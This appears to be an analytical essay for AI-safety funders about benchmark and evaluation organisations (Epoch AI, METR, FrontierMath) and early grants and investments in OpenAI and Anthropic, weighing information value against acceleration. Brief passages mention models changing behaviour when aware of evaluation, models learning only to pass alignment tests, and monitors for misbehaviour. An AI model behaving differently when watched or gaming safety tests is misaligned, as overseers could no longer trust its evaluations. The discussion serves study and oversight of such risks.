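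Most of the argument has been about two evaluation organisations, which test what AI systems can do or how they behave. Epoch AI builds benchmarks and publishes data and forecasts about AI progress. METR, a nonprofit, tests what models can do on their own, and in 2026 its staff began working inside Anthropic.

### The case for funding tests

Many rules and promises about AI depend on somebody knowing what a model can do. Under an if-then commitment, for example, a company promises to pause training or tighten security once its models reach a stated level of ability. The promise is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has reached that level. Sixteen AI companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Open Philanthropy argued in its 2025 call for proposals on capability evaluations that people with very different expectations about AI can accept an if-then commitment,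 because it takes effect only if the models get that good.

A company has reasons to play down what its own models can do, so outsiders need to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Without METR, the public would have had only Anthropic's opinion on whether they had crossed it.

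Some people who worry about AI think testing it is pointless. Under Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, the forum post that announced the call, a commenter argued that tests feed into company safety policies that are mere "safety-washing", and that nobody can base a useful decision on the tests anyway. Someone replying for Open Philanthropy said that companies aren't the main audience and that their voluntary policies shouldn't settle such decisions in the long run. They conceded that existing tests were imperfect proxies and would have to get harder before anyone could rely on them. Neither raised the possibility that harder tests might help the companies build better models.

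### What the 2025 call asked for

Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million and wanted harder benchmarks because the existing ones were becoming too easy. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, the best score by an AI model had risen from 56% to 87.7%, while experts with PhDs scored 69.7%. Easy tests can only rule out a risk. A model that fails one probably can't do the dangerous thing, but a pass is not very informative. Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a risk, meaning that a high score would be strong evidence that a model could cause serious harm. Such tests would probably need tasks that take world-class experts days.

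It also had evidence that people use such tests, since the British and American AI safety institutes had already run benchmarks from its 2023 call when testing new models before release.

The call barely addressed acceleration. It listed five necessary criteria for a new benchmark (relevance to catastrophic risk, a focus on agents, measuring what it claims to measure, difficulty and good scientific practice), but none concerned whether a company could use the benchmark to improve its models. Much further down, the call included "Avoiding turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets" among the kinds of guidance the funder would pay someone to write. Applicants could therefore choose to research the problem, but most could ignore it.

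Some of the other criteria probably help by accident. Open Philanthropy wanted authors to keep representative test questions private so that models couldn't have seen the answers in training, which also keeps companies from optimising for those questions. It preferred tests of specific dangerous skills, such as hacking, to tests of general coding ability, and fewer companies would want to optimise for the dangerous skills. But the first skill on its list was AI research itself, which it acknowledged developers have strong economic incentives to improve.

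The optional items in the call are more concerning. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks that run in widely used software, give partial credit and let the model try again after feedback. All of these features are also useful to someone training a model by reinforcement learning. Open Philanthropy also asked for research on the returns from different ways of improving a model after its main training, which a company could use to decide where to spend its own money. Open Philanthropy may well have raised these problems with individual applicants, but the call gave researchers no reason to think about them.

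### How tests can do harm

Companies improve their models partly by trying many changes on small or half-trained ones and keeping the changes that help. A hard, well-made benchmark helps with this even if no model trains on its questions. A commenter on the January 2025 forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that a company can use tests of many small models and intermediate versions to make further progress, while testing the finished model only measures the progress already made. The danger therefore depends largely on how often the company can run the test. The company learns much less if the evaluation organisation keeps the questions to itself and grades only finished models.

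Someone in the same discussion asked whether this mattered, given that AI companies already have a vast supply of hard problems. Someone replied that very difficult, high-quality benchmarks are much scarcer than training data. That was plausible in early 2025, but companies now pay specialised firms to build such tests. A new one from a nonprofit should therefore matter less, unless it covers something the others have missed.

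Methods for drawing out a model's full ability pose a different problem. An evaluation organisation has to look for good prompts, tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan, run programs and check its work), because a weak test makes a model look safer than it is. These methods can change results a great deal. Open Philanthropy's call cites METR's preliminary test of OpenAI's o1-preview, in which the model did significantly better after METR changed the scaffolding. It also cites a study in which further training improved GPT-4's results by 26 percentage points, but changes to the agent software made no statistically significant difference.

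Neither result is evidence of whether companies learn these methods from outsiders. An evaluation organisation can fairly reply that companies earn money by getting the most out of their models and have far more people working on it. It can also publish the score and describe the scaffolding only in outline. The worry is more serious where an outside group has spent months on a skill that companies have neglected.

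Striking results can attract investment as well. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that OpenAI put o3's FrontierMath score in its marketing, and thought such scores played a crucial part in attracting attention and money. Investors also pay for measurement directly. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists Sequoia Capital Global Equities, which commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning, and a unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater. Nobody seems to have estimated how much investment any of this caused. Christiano and Habryka couldn't agree on how much ChatGPT had sped up AI, and the effect of a chart is presumably smaller and harder to isolate.

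Evaluators reply that governments and the public see the same results. This defence works only if governments and the public act on those results, and legislatures rarely act within a week, as investors can.

Finally, a passed test can reassure people who ought to stay worried. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affects its behaviour. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's training made a model safe or only taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thought talk of "auditing" companies was premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI might try to escape human control. The Safetywashing study found a related weakness in many safety benchmarks. Evaluation organisations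 mostly agree with this criticism. METR has publicly tried to correct the belief that it officially oversees all the large AI companies and would warn everyone if it saw something alarming.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, some at research level. Epoch announced it in November 2024, and more than 60 mathematicians contributed. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or put them in shared online editors. Many of the mathematicians assumed that Epoch would keep everything private and run all the tests itself.

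On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored far higher on FrontierMath than any earlier model, and a new version of Epoch's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support. Many contributors still didn't know what that support involved. In January 2025 the forum post made the connection widely known, and Epoch explained the arrangement.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising. OpenAI would get those 50 problems without the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI could therefore run most of the benchmark as often as it liked during development, and its rivals couldn't. That was unfair to the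 rivals, but a funder worried about acceleration might prefer it to full publication, which would have given every company the same tool.

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologised and wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who paid for the work and who could see the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later described a looser restriction, under which it needed permission to make OpenAI's role public but had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The two accounts are consistent if the contract only stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an unnamed AI company was funding the work, and could have told all of them.

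Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters told him to get that in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributing mathematician answered that a written promise wouldn't reassure him much either, because he couldn't see how anyone would check it. Even a company that kept such a promise could still use the problems to choose between training methods, the use that most concerned the critics.

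Some contributors probably thought they were helping to build a warning system. Whatever effect the benchmark had on AI progress, they had to decide whether to help without knowing the real terms. Even commenters who didn't object to OpenAI's funding or access objected to the secrecy.

Epoch says it approached several potential sponsors before OpenAI. One commenter roughly estimated that the benchmark cost $400,000 to $2 million. Open Philanthropy had given Epoch $6.9 million in April 2023 and $4.1 million in April 2024, so a philanthropic funder could apparently have paid for a private version. If a cautious funder declines to pay for a benchmark because a company might misuse it, the company may pay for it instead and get access as part of the deal.

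### What the scores show

| When | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best available | under 2% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, tested by OpenAI | 25.2% |
| April 2025 | Released version of o3, tested by Epoch | about 10% |
| January 2026 | All models combined, hardest tier only | 17 of 48 private problems |
| September 2026 | Best available | 94% |

These figures don't form a single series. OpenAI's December test used much more computing power than ordinary use would, and the version of o3 it released was different. The January 2026 figure, from Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, counts a problem as solved if any model ever solved it, and covers only Tier 4, a later and harder set. The last figure comes from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

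The scores show that models got much better at hard mathematics, but not whether FrontierMath contributed. Scores would have risen steeply if companies had used the benchmark to guide their research, but also if companies had ignored it and built better models. Comparing OpenAI's results on the problems whose solutions it holds with its results on the rest would help show whether it tuned its models to the benchmark. Even a large gap would not mean that AI in general had arrived sooner, since a model tuned to one test may be no better at anything else. Settling the question would require OpenAI's records of which experiments it ran on FrontierMath and what it decided as a result.

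My guess is that FrontierMath mainly measured progress and sped it up slightly, if at all, because OpenAI had good reasons to improve at mathematics and plenty of other ways to check its progress. The benefit is clearer. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI progress than most forecasters, had predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026. Without a hard benchmark, he and others could much more easily have avoided noticing how wrong they were.

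In the original discussion, one participant thought the benefit of informing the world outweighed the acceleration. He cared less about when advanced AI arrives than about how abruptly it improves once it does, and he couldn't see how FrontierMath affected that. A critic agreed that abruptness matters more but still thought the harm outweighed the benefit, partly because Epoch avoided talking about the dangers in public, so people would learn that AI was advancing quickly but not why they should worry. A funder's view of Epoch depends a good deal on this point, because information about AI progress makes some people cautious and others keen to invest.

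### Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch and launched Mechanize with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had also worked there. The startup makes simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data, and aims to automate all work. According to TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025), people objected to that aim and to the damage to Epoch's reputation. One of Epoch's directors posted "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis." Dyos (2025) also covered the story for Fortune in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*.

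Epoch's account reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which critics read as approval. They also suspected that Mechanize would use benchmarks or know-how that donors had paid Epoch to develop. Some people also criticised Open Philanthropy, Epoch's largest donor. One critic had implied that it funded Mechanize, but agreed to correct this when challenged, because nobody had shown that it knew about the startup or chose to support it. He still thought some of its money had probably supported the founders' early work, though the public evidence doesn't establish that either.

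The founders did take their skills with them, and a grant to Epoch helps people develop those same skills. Someone who can design a realistic task, write a reliable scoring program and find where models fail can sell the same work to companies as training material. This would be true at any evaluation organisation, however carefully it guarded its test questions.

Besiroglu and Erdil's writing since 2023 on whether AI automation could cause explosive economic growth would have been a poor warning sign for a funder. Many people study that question because it worries them, and a funder who treated an interest in automation as a warning sign would turn away many of the best forecasters.

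Epoch has since said openly that its staff are split on whether advancing AI is good for the world and that the organisation is neutral. It admits that many of its projects may advance AI, including FrontierMath and its research on how models improve with scale, and says it chooses them because they improve public understanding. It lists six questions it considers before taking on a partner, such as whether the work will be public and whether Epoch will keep editorial control, but none is about whether the work would speed up AI. Epoch also holds shares in AI and semiconductor companies because it expects them to rise when its work matters most, but they would also rise if its work helped the industry.

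Epoch did change its disclosure practice. It now commits to disclosing all industry sponsorship and data access, and the page stating this commitment also lists its paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic.

Epoch's main funder, Open Philanthropy, continued to support it despite this. It gave Epoch $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, though it may have made the decision earlier. In October 2026, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it gave another $22.7 million, the largest grant Epoch lists. Tallinn, usually among the more cautious donors, gave $600,000 in January 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000 in 2026. These funders either thought Epoch's information was worth the risk or thought the risk was smaller than its critics did.

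### METR's graph

METR is best known for a graph of how long a task AI can complete. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour.

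When METR published the method in March 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that rate, models would reach a horizon of eight hours, a full working day, in about 23 months. The data for 2024 and 2025 alone suggested a doubling time nearer four months, which would shorten that to about 13 months, so forecasters watch each new data point closely.

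METR uses the estimates when it reviews companies' claims about risk, as in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the trend for *AI 2027*, a scenario meant to alarm people about the pace of AI. In January 2026, the venture capital firm Sequoia cited the same trend to persuade founders that agents that can work for long stretches were a great business opportunity.

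The graph is probably less useful as a training target than FrontierMath was. A company can't train a model on a trend line, and would need the underlying tasks to test small models. The graph is more likely to accelerate AI by attracting investment. A funder considering METR has to decide whether the graph has made more difference to people who want to slow AI down or to people who want to build it. I don't think anyone knows. Governments have few other simple measures of progress, though, while investors can look at sales.

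### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, on clearly better terms than those of an earlier agreement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an internal report for METR under that earlier agreement. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, although it didn't ask for any redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement, but it can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

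METR soon used that power in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main measurement used Anthropic's in-house version of a capabilities index that Epoch had created, so at least one frontier company has adopted an outside group's measure.

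Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. If that is true, it is unusually direct support for the worry that evaluation results can speed up AI. But Anthropic also has ordinary commercial reasons for secrecy, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. A committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused to hand over the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

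The redactions reduce the risk of acceleration but increase the risk of false assurance, because readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. METR at least said which of its conclusions depended on redacted material.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. The company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to intermediate versions of the model and monitoring records. A second METR assessment would test the monitoring. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an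 Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Apollo's terms deal with false assurance more directly than most. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

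Goodfire's agreement should matter most to a funder worried about acceleration. Its researchers will use interpretability tools to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs, mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. Better debugging may well make a model safer, but Hobbhahn and Chan had warned that good interpretability tools could also speed up capabilities work. A funder asked to support such embedded work should treat it as research for a frontier company and apply the technical checklist.

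Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough to check Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it is given. He quoted METR's admission that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He thought METR might have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. METR deserves credit for disclosing this in its own report, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. The field is so small, though, that a rule against friendships would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

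Who pays the evaluator is a separate problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this sort of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. With this much company funding, evaluations will happen whether or not philanthropists pay for them, so the main benefit of a grant is that an evaluation organisation can keep working even if it loses a company's goodwill.

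### What to ask before funding a test

A funder should ask who else is paying and ask to see the contracts, because a list of sponsors wouldn't have revealed who owned FrontierMath. It should also ask about shares in AI companies and any free model access the applicant couldn't do the work without. Some applicants will have signed agreements that stop them from naming a sponsor. A commenter on the FrontierMath post suggested asking such organisations whether they have any undisclosed funder and letting them answer yes, no or "can't reply". An applicant who can't reply should at least explain what would have to change before they could.

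The next question is who will see the test's questions and answers, and how often they can run it. It matters a lot whether a company sends its finished model to the evaluators or keeps a copy of the test on its own computers. If a company needs a copy, the contract should cover both training and whether the company may use the scores to choose between experimental models, and the evaluators should keep some problems that the company never sees. The evaluators also need decent security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March and had tried to get internal data through an exposed part of its systems in May. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation that holds a frontier company's secrets will attract more attempts.

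The applicant should state separately what it plans to publish of the scores, the tasks, the scoring code and the methods for getting the best performance from a model. The public mostly needs the scores and enough detail to judge them. If the two researchers keep their scoring code private, they could still publish a few sample tasks and give the full set to a government institute that can check their work. Other academics couldn't build on secret tests, so anyone who wants to insist on secrecy should first find out whether frontier companies already have something better. If a company can require redactions, the applicant needs the right to say that it did so and which conclusions the redactions affected.

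The most uncomfortable question is what the staff may do next. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts, and a funder can ask for something similar where staff handle a company's secrets. A funder can't stop a talented benchmark designer from starting a company, and in California, where many of these people work, the courts generally won't enforce an agreement not to compete. But it can require that tasks and code paid for by the grant stay with the organisation, and that staff tell their employer when they start planning a business in the same area. It can also ask the two researchers what they hope to be doing in three years. People who already want to sell training environments to AI companies will sometimes say so, especially if they see nothing wrong with it.

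## Judging AI companies and organisations close to them

Epoch's funders did not set out to support Mechanize, but some have deliberately funded companies that build advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. A few years later, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz were among the first investors in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded.

Both companies would do badly on the technical checklist because they work mainly on making AI more capable. Supporters justified the money by the return they expected, either influence over the company or profits to spend on safety. An evaluator has to judge how likely that return is and how much the company gains in the meantime.

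### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years as general support, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. OpenAI was then a nonprofit, less than two years old, and worked mostly on advancing AI. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

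OpenAI had originally asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this much broader arrangement in response. It thought general support would probably do some good by itself but said the case for the grant depended on the partnership. If transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrived within 20 years, the organisations building it would matter far more than those that only studied its risks. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to build it. A partnership with one of them would let it encourage safety research, make such research more respectable and react to events that nobody could predict a decade ahead.

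The main risk it discussed was a disagreement about openness. OpenAI had initially stressed that AI should be widely distributed, while Open Philanthropy thought developers might need to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017 OpenAI's public statements had moved closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of a clear disagreement, though it expected some might emerge.

In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy didn't mention the possibility that the money would speed up AI. It may well have discussed this privately, since it wrote that explaining its full thinking about the size of the grant would be prohibitively difficult. Still, acceleration is the obvious objection to giving unrestricted money to a capabilities lab.

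Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI drew criticism almost immediately. By early April 2017, Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* had argued that DeepMind had enjoyed a comfortable lead and could have taken the time to check its work, whereas a credible rival would make both labs hurry. Even if neither lab was on the way to superintelligence, Hoffman thought the grant was a distraction, because it was larger than Open Philanthropy's recent grants to four safety organisations combined and took up Karnofsky's time. Commenters answered that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already had big research groups, and that DeepMind's victories at the board game Go had done far more to start a race, especially in Asia. They were right that Hoffman's picture of two competing labs was too simple. The race that followed ChatGPT resembles what he feared, but that doesn't show whether this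 grant contributed to it.

### How much difference the money made

The grant was large for OpenAI at the time. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that the nonprofit spent $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. If Open Philanthropy paid in equal yearly instalments, the grant covered about 35% of spending in 2017 and 19% in 2018. The full $30 million was about a quarter of all contributions to the nonprofit over the grant's three years.

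Elon Musk was OpenAI's biggest backer in 2017. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he gave roughly $38 million in donations and rent. OpenAI says other donors gave the nonprofit more than $90 million in total, so Open Philanthropy supplied at most a third of that.

Open Philanthropy's share of the non-Musk money was probably much higher early on. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces co-founder Greg Brockman's notes from November 2017. Musk had complained to Brockman that he was supplying 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website hadn't contributed. The nonprofit received about $47 million in 2016 and 2017. If Musk's figure was roughly right, everyone else had given about $14 million, and Open Philanthropy's first $10 million would have been most of it.

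OpenAI's founders found other donors when they needed to. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Sam Altman testified about this at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said Musk stopped his quarterly $5 million donations after failing to get control in 2017, which left OpenAI very little time before its money ran out. The filings fit this account, since the nonprofit's net assets at the end of 2017 equalled about three months of that year's spending. Altman testified that he and Brockman then raised about $50 million from charitable donors. Some of that may have been Open Philanthropy's later instalments.

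Brockman also wrote in his notes that, at that point, "more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", which helps the grant's defenders. OpenAI published the notes to help its side in the lawsuit and chose which passages to include, but Brockman was writing privately and had no obvious reason to play down the value of donations. His remark is compatible with Altman's testimony, because a lab may have no immediate use for extra money and still run out a few months later.

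Someone who had reviewed the correspondence and discussed it with Karnofsky gave essentially no weight to the idea that OpenAI needed the grant to start. That is surely right, because OpenAI had already been operating for more than a year. This person thought it more likely that, without the grant, OpenAI would have gone to investors sooner or its first donors would have given more. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, $30 million would last about seven months, so the grant may have delayed OpenAI in going to investors by several months. It's hard to say whether that delay was good or bad.

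A critic of this account compared ambitious AI research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model impressive enough to attract very large investments. With no other money, the grant buys 30 draws, and the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

If OpenAI could already afford 100 draws, another 30 would raise its chance of success from about 63% to 73%. The figures for cost and success are illustrative, but the example shows that a grant has less effect when the recipient has plenty of other money.

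The defender thought this was a bad analogy, because investors back a good story and a series of small milestones rather than waiting for one spectacular result. The defender also argued that OpenAI could have turned to its founding donors, who had publicly committed up to $1 billion. The first reply is reasonable, but the second looks weak now, since only about $130 million had arrived by the end of 2019.

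### What the board seat achieved

OpenAI's filings list Karnofsky as a director from 2017 to 2021. The person who had discussed the grant with him said Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. This person also said that there might be legal limits on what anyone could disclose, and that one director's influence on any board is hard to establish.

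OpenAI's change of mind about openness can't be attributed to the board seat, because it had begun before the grant. A commenter on Hoffman's post credited much of it to safety-minded people who had gone to work there. A funder that wants influence over a lab should therefore consider whether safety-minded staff at the lab already provide it.

The most important decision during Karnofsky's time on the board was probably to create a for-profit subsidiary. According to Altman's testimony, the remaining directors approved it after Musk resigned in February 2018. A supporter of the grant could say that Karnofsky was there to protect the nonprofit's control, while a critic could say he was on the board when OpenAI took on investors who would want it to grow. Outsiders can't tell which description is fairer without records of what he argued for.

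Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. His wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board the same year, and some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. In November 2023 she was one of the directors who dismissed Altman, who returned on the condition that the old board leave. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer named Toner and another former director among the witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them. Altman said he disagreed with their assessments.

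Critics of the grant treat this episode as proof that the seat was worthless. One defender pointed out that prediction market traders had thought Altman might well stay away, so the failure wasn't obvious even that week, let alone in 2017. Someone else thought the real mistake was that safety-minded people later failed to keep their seats. Both points have some merit. But the directors' legal power to dismiss Altman was worth much less if he could take the staff and investors with him, and a funder can consider that risk before accepting a seat.

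### Approval, recruitment and Karnofsky's defence

In *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, Remmelt (2023) asked others to assess the support AI safety donors had given to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the OpenAI grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. He said it had bought influence cheaply, and he credited that influence with making OpenAI pay more attention to alignment. The main downside he could imagine was that the grant had served as an endorsement and led people from effective altruism to work at OpenAI.

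Nick Laing objected that Greenblatt had left out acceleration. He thought even a 0.001% contribution to the race between AI companies might make the grant strongly net-negative. Greenblatt answered that a 0.001% speed-up would be well worth accepting to make OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, although he expected the real speed-up to be far larger. Laing liked the argument, but his instinct was that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the good from the 5% shift. He was so unsure of this that a decent counterargument could have reversed his view.

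Greenblatt also estimated that people with effective altruist or similar motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI, which he acknowledged was higher than most people's estimates. He thought the grant money itself had made little difference by comparison, and that most of those people would have worked there without it. His figures are less favourable to the grant than he suggested, because if it caused only 5% of that effect (a share chosen for illustration), it brought advanced AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. Christiano guessed that his own work at OpenAI had an effect of a few days.

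Open Philanthropy had wanted some of this recruitment. It expected that working closely with a leading lab would, among other benefits, improve career options for people interested in safety. It also described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned" with its own staff, which a young researcher could easily have read as a recommendation.

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* (January 2023), Patel asked Karnofsky about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had also set good precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also said that judging the grant was different from judging OpenAI, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He didn't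 count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

The distinction between the grant and the organisation is fair. Someone can think OpenAI has been bad for the world and still think a seat on its board was worth $30 million. But Karnofsky spoke ten months before the board failed to remove Altman, when the seat's value was easier to defend.

| Question | On record | Still a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI need the money? | It had little in reserve at the end of 2017 | What it would have cut without the grant |
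| Would others have paid? | It raised about $50 million from donors after Musk stopped | Whether they would have paid in early 2017, and what they would have asked for |
| Did the seat matter? | Karnofsky was a director while the board approved the for-profit subsidiary | Whether he changed any decision |
| Did approval matter? | Open Philanthropy publicly praised OpenAI's leaders | How many people took jobs there because of it |

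### Investing in Anthropic

Tallinn and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which valued the company at about $1 billion. Before its collapse, FTX bought $500 million of non-voting shares in a later round. Tallinn has explained his thinking publicly in more detail than most investors do.

He says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so he believes ordinary venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't, perhaps at a better price for the founders. His giving depends on his wealth, and if AI advances quickly, his shares should do well just when safety work most needs money.

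Tallinn admits that this last reason has a practical weakness. He can't give away the money from his shares until someone buys them, and private shares can be hard to sell. He has called illiquidity a big constraint on his philanthropy. If advanced AI arrives very soon, the policy fails in the situation it is meant for.

His argument about other investors is stronger when applied to his money than to his name. He says the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a large part, and he finds it plausible, though he isn't sure, that having sympathetic investors helped with early recruiting. If it did, he and Moskovitz gave Anthropic something that a venture capital firm couldn't easily have provided.

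Tallinn has also said that he is unsure whether such support does more good than harm, and that this question comes up repeatedly in debates at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. At the time, he hesitated over whether investing would signal approval, and he discussed this with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent pessimists about AI. He doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined to invest. This is honest, but it means that one of the field's main donors can't say with confidence whether one of his most important decisions helped.

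Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. He didn't want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited several people from his community, and he suspected it wanted their implicit endorsement. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased in its favour.

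Dai had considered that Anthropic might be inviting people like him to hold it to account. But a separate legal entity would have owned the shares on the small investors' behalf, and its manager would have had the votes. Dai accepted that this is common for startups, but noted that the votes can be passed through to each investor and that the manager wasn't known for worrying much about AI risk. He would have lent his reputation to the company without gaining any say in it.

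One commenter replied to Dai that his investment would have been trivial beside Anthropic's other funding, and that he could have bought shares and still criticised the company. Another disagreed, arguing that money matters more in the first round than later, when many investors want to take part, and that much of Anthropic's early staff had joined because safety people seemed to approve of it. The second commenter added that investors who criticise a company may be shut out of later rounds. They also lose money if their criticism works, for instance by leading to strict regulation, and they spend time among people who will try to win them over. The commenter allowed that at least one investor had plausibly made the right choice, but thought most had done nothing to counteract these pressures.

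This is a good argument about incentives, but it doesn't show that Tallinn has held back. People who decline to invest may not speak freely either. Dai based his opinion of the safety views of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly on a private document, which he thought it would be bad manners to discuss in public. The earliest comment he could recall about turning down the investment dates from 2023.

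Tallinn accepts as fair a further criticism based on functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. A refusal by all safety-minded investors might make a difference even if one investor's refusal would not. Dai himself doesn't rely on this theory, because he doubts that people's decisions are similar enough. The practical argument for coordinating doesn't depend on it. If a company has approached five respected donors, it may be able to replace any one of them but find it hard to replace all five, so a donor can phone the other four.

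### The disputes of 2026

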